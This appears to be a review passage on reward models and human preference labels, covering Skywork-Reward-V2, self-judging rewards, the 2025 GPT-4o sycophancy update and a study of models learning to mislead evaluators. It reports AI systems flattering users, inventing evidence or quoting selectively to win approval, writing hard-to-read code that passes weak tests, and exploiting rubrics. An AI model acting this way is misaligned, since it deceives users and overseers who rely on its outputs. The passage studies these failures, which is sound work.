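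*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes an attempt to clean up these labels on a large scale. The researchers collected 40 million public preference pairs and repeated the following steps eight times on a small part of them:

1. People check some of the pairs under a strict protocol.
2. A reward model trains on labels from language models, and the researchers test it on the human-checked pairs.
3. A search finds unchecked pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
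4. Several language models label the new pairs by vote, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.

The search retrieves more pairs where the reward model performs worse. If the reward model gives the correct choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the search retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is four at $p=0.6$ and one at $p=0.9$.

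These rounds covered about a million pairs, and people took no part in the rest of the work. Pairs passed automatically if the reward model agreed with their existing labels, and language models reassessed the others. The researchers also screened pairs with a separate reward model trained only on human-checked labels, and they kept 26 million pairs.

The resulting 8B reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) still treats the 8B model as the state of the art among reward models that output a single score.

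To see which steps mattered, the researchers varied the first round. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding the retrieved examples raised the score by another 0.9 points. The researchers then varied what they gave the human annotators to work with.

| What the annotators could use | Average score |
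|---|---|
| Reward model before the new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and criteria | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and code execution | 74.2 |

When annotators saw only the conversation and the answers, their labels added 0.4 points, which is within the difference of up to 0.6 points that the researchers found between the three sets of pairs before the experiment. Most of the benefit appeared when annotators could look things up and run code. The language models in the comparison did not have the same tools, so the experiment cannot separate the value of human judgement from the value of the tools.

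Label quality mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the earlier 70B model. The labelled answers came from more than 40 public sources, so they did not have to come from a developer's latest model. But the benchmarks use fixed answers too, so they do not test whether a reward model stays accurate while a language model trains against it.

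### Human labels, self-judging and checkable rewards in 2026

Some recent research also gives model judges tools and checks their judgments against human labels. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the researchers train a smaller judge on judgments from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, keeping only those whose scores reproduce the human preference. Of the 11,078 examples they rejected, 74% ranked the two answers in the opposite order from the person. The researchers treat the human label as always correct, so they may also discard some examples in which the model was right and the person was wrong.

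*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) also uses existing human preference pairs to train one model that writes scoring criteria and another that applies them. Both methods reuse human labels and do not require people to label each new version of a model.

Other projects add self-judging to a reward that a program can check. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model answers questions about audio recordings, and a copy of the same model compares its lines of reasoning in pairs. The reward for an attempt $s$ is

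$$R(s)=R_{\text{outcome}}(s)+\alpha\,R_{\text{self}}(s),$$

where $R_{\text{self}}$ is the attempt's average result against the other attempts, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If four attempts are all correct, the outcome reward cannot distinguish them. An attempt that wins two comparisons and ties one still gets a self-judging score of 0.83, so training favors its reasoning.

A model's own verdicts can fail as a reward even when they catch every violation. *RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment in which every attempt failed the task, so only the penalties for breaking rules could guide training. Training worked in every run when a simple program applied the rules. When a copy of the model applied them instead, it found all the same violations but also flagged about 6% of acceptable behavior, and training had no effect. Freezing the copy did not help, so the false alarms caused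 the failure, rather than changes in the copy.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even detailed written criteria can become easier to exploit as the model adapts to them. Like human labels, the criteria may need revision as the model changes.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

New human feedback can introduce a flaw. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

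OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company normally applies supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

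The ratings were people's judgments of ChatGPT's own answers, as proponents of human labels recommend. But a rating mostly reflects how someone feels about an answer at the time. A tenant may give a thumbs-up to a confident reply about a thirty-day deadline and only later learn that the deadline does not apply. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

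The ratings' contribution is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to compare the update with an otherwise identical version trained without them.

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users with a control group, and the results were favorable. A randomized test can show that people like a model, but not that the model is good for them. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Acting on their careful judgement could have prevented the sycophancy, which quick human ratings probably helped cause.

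Meta was more cautious with user signals. Nie and colleagues found them noisy even after heavy filtering and gave them a secondary role, behind rankings from trained annotators.

Another approach is to identify careless users and ignore their labels. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If fully attentive users choose the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ between 0 and 1 chooses it with probability

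$$\tfrac12+\eta\,(\mu-\tfrac12).$$

With $\mu=0.7$, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, a half-attentive user 60% and a user who clicks at random 50%. After enough choices, the developer can estimate each user's attentiveness. This method removes noise but would not have addressed GPT-4o's problem, because if the stronger model also flatters more, a user who always rewards flattery will look highly attentive.

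### Can training mislead the people who judge?

A more serious concern is that a model might learn to make its mistakes harder for people to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a 7B model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7B model wrote programs. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

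| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5% | 41.0 → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2% | 46.7 → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the rise in approval came from more convincing mistakes. On the reading task, the models invented evidence or quoted selectively. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests. However, the programming reward came from passing the two easiest tests, not from human labels. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their evaluators tended to check programs in a similar way.

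The evaluators were also poor judges even before reinforcement learning. They were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers, where guessing would be wrong half the time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The code cut each passage to roughly a tenth of the average length before showing it to the model. GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

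Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the original decline in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the way it answered.

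In a reply published in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that their setup is realistic because people with limited time cannot check long documents and developers with less computing power often have to shorten texts. This reasonably describes hurried labeling, but it makes the result much narrower than a finding about human feedback in general. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluation or the other two experiments, so their work does not show whether people would still accept more wrong answers from a model trained on the full passages.
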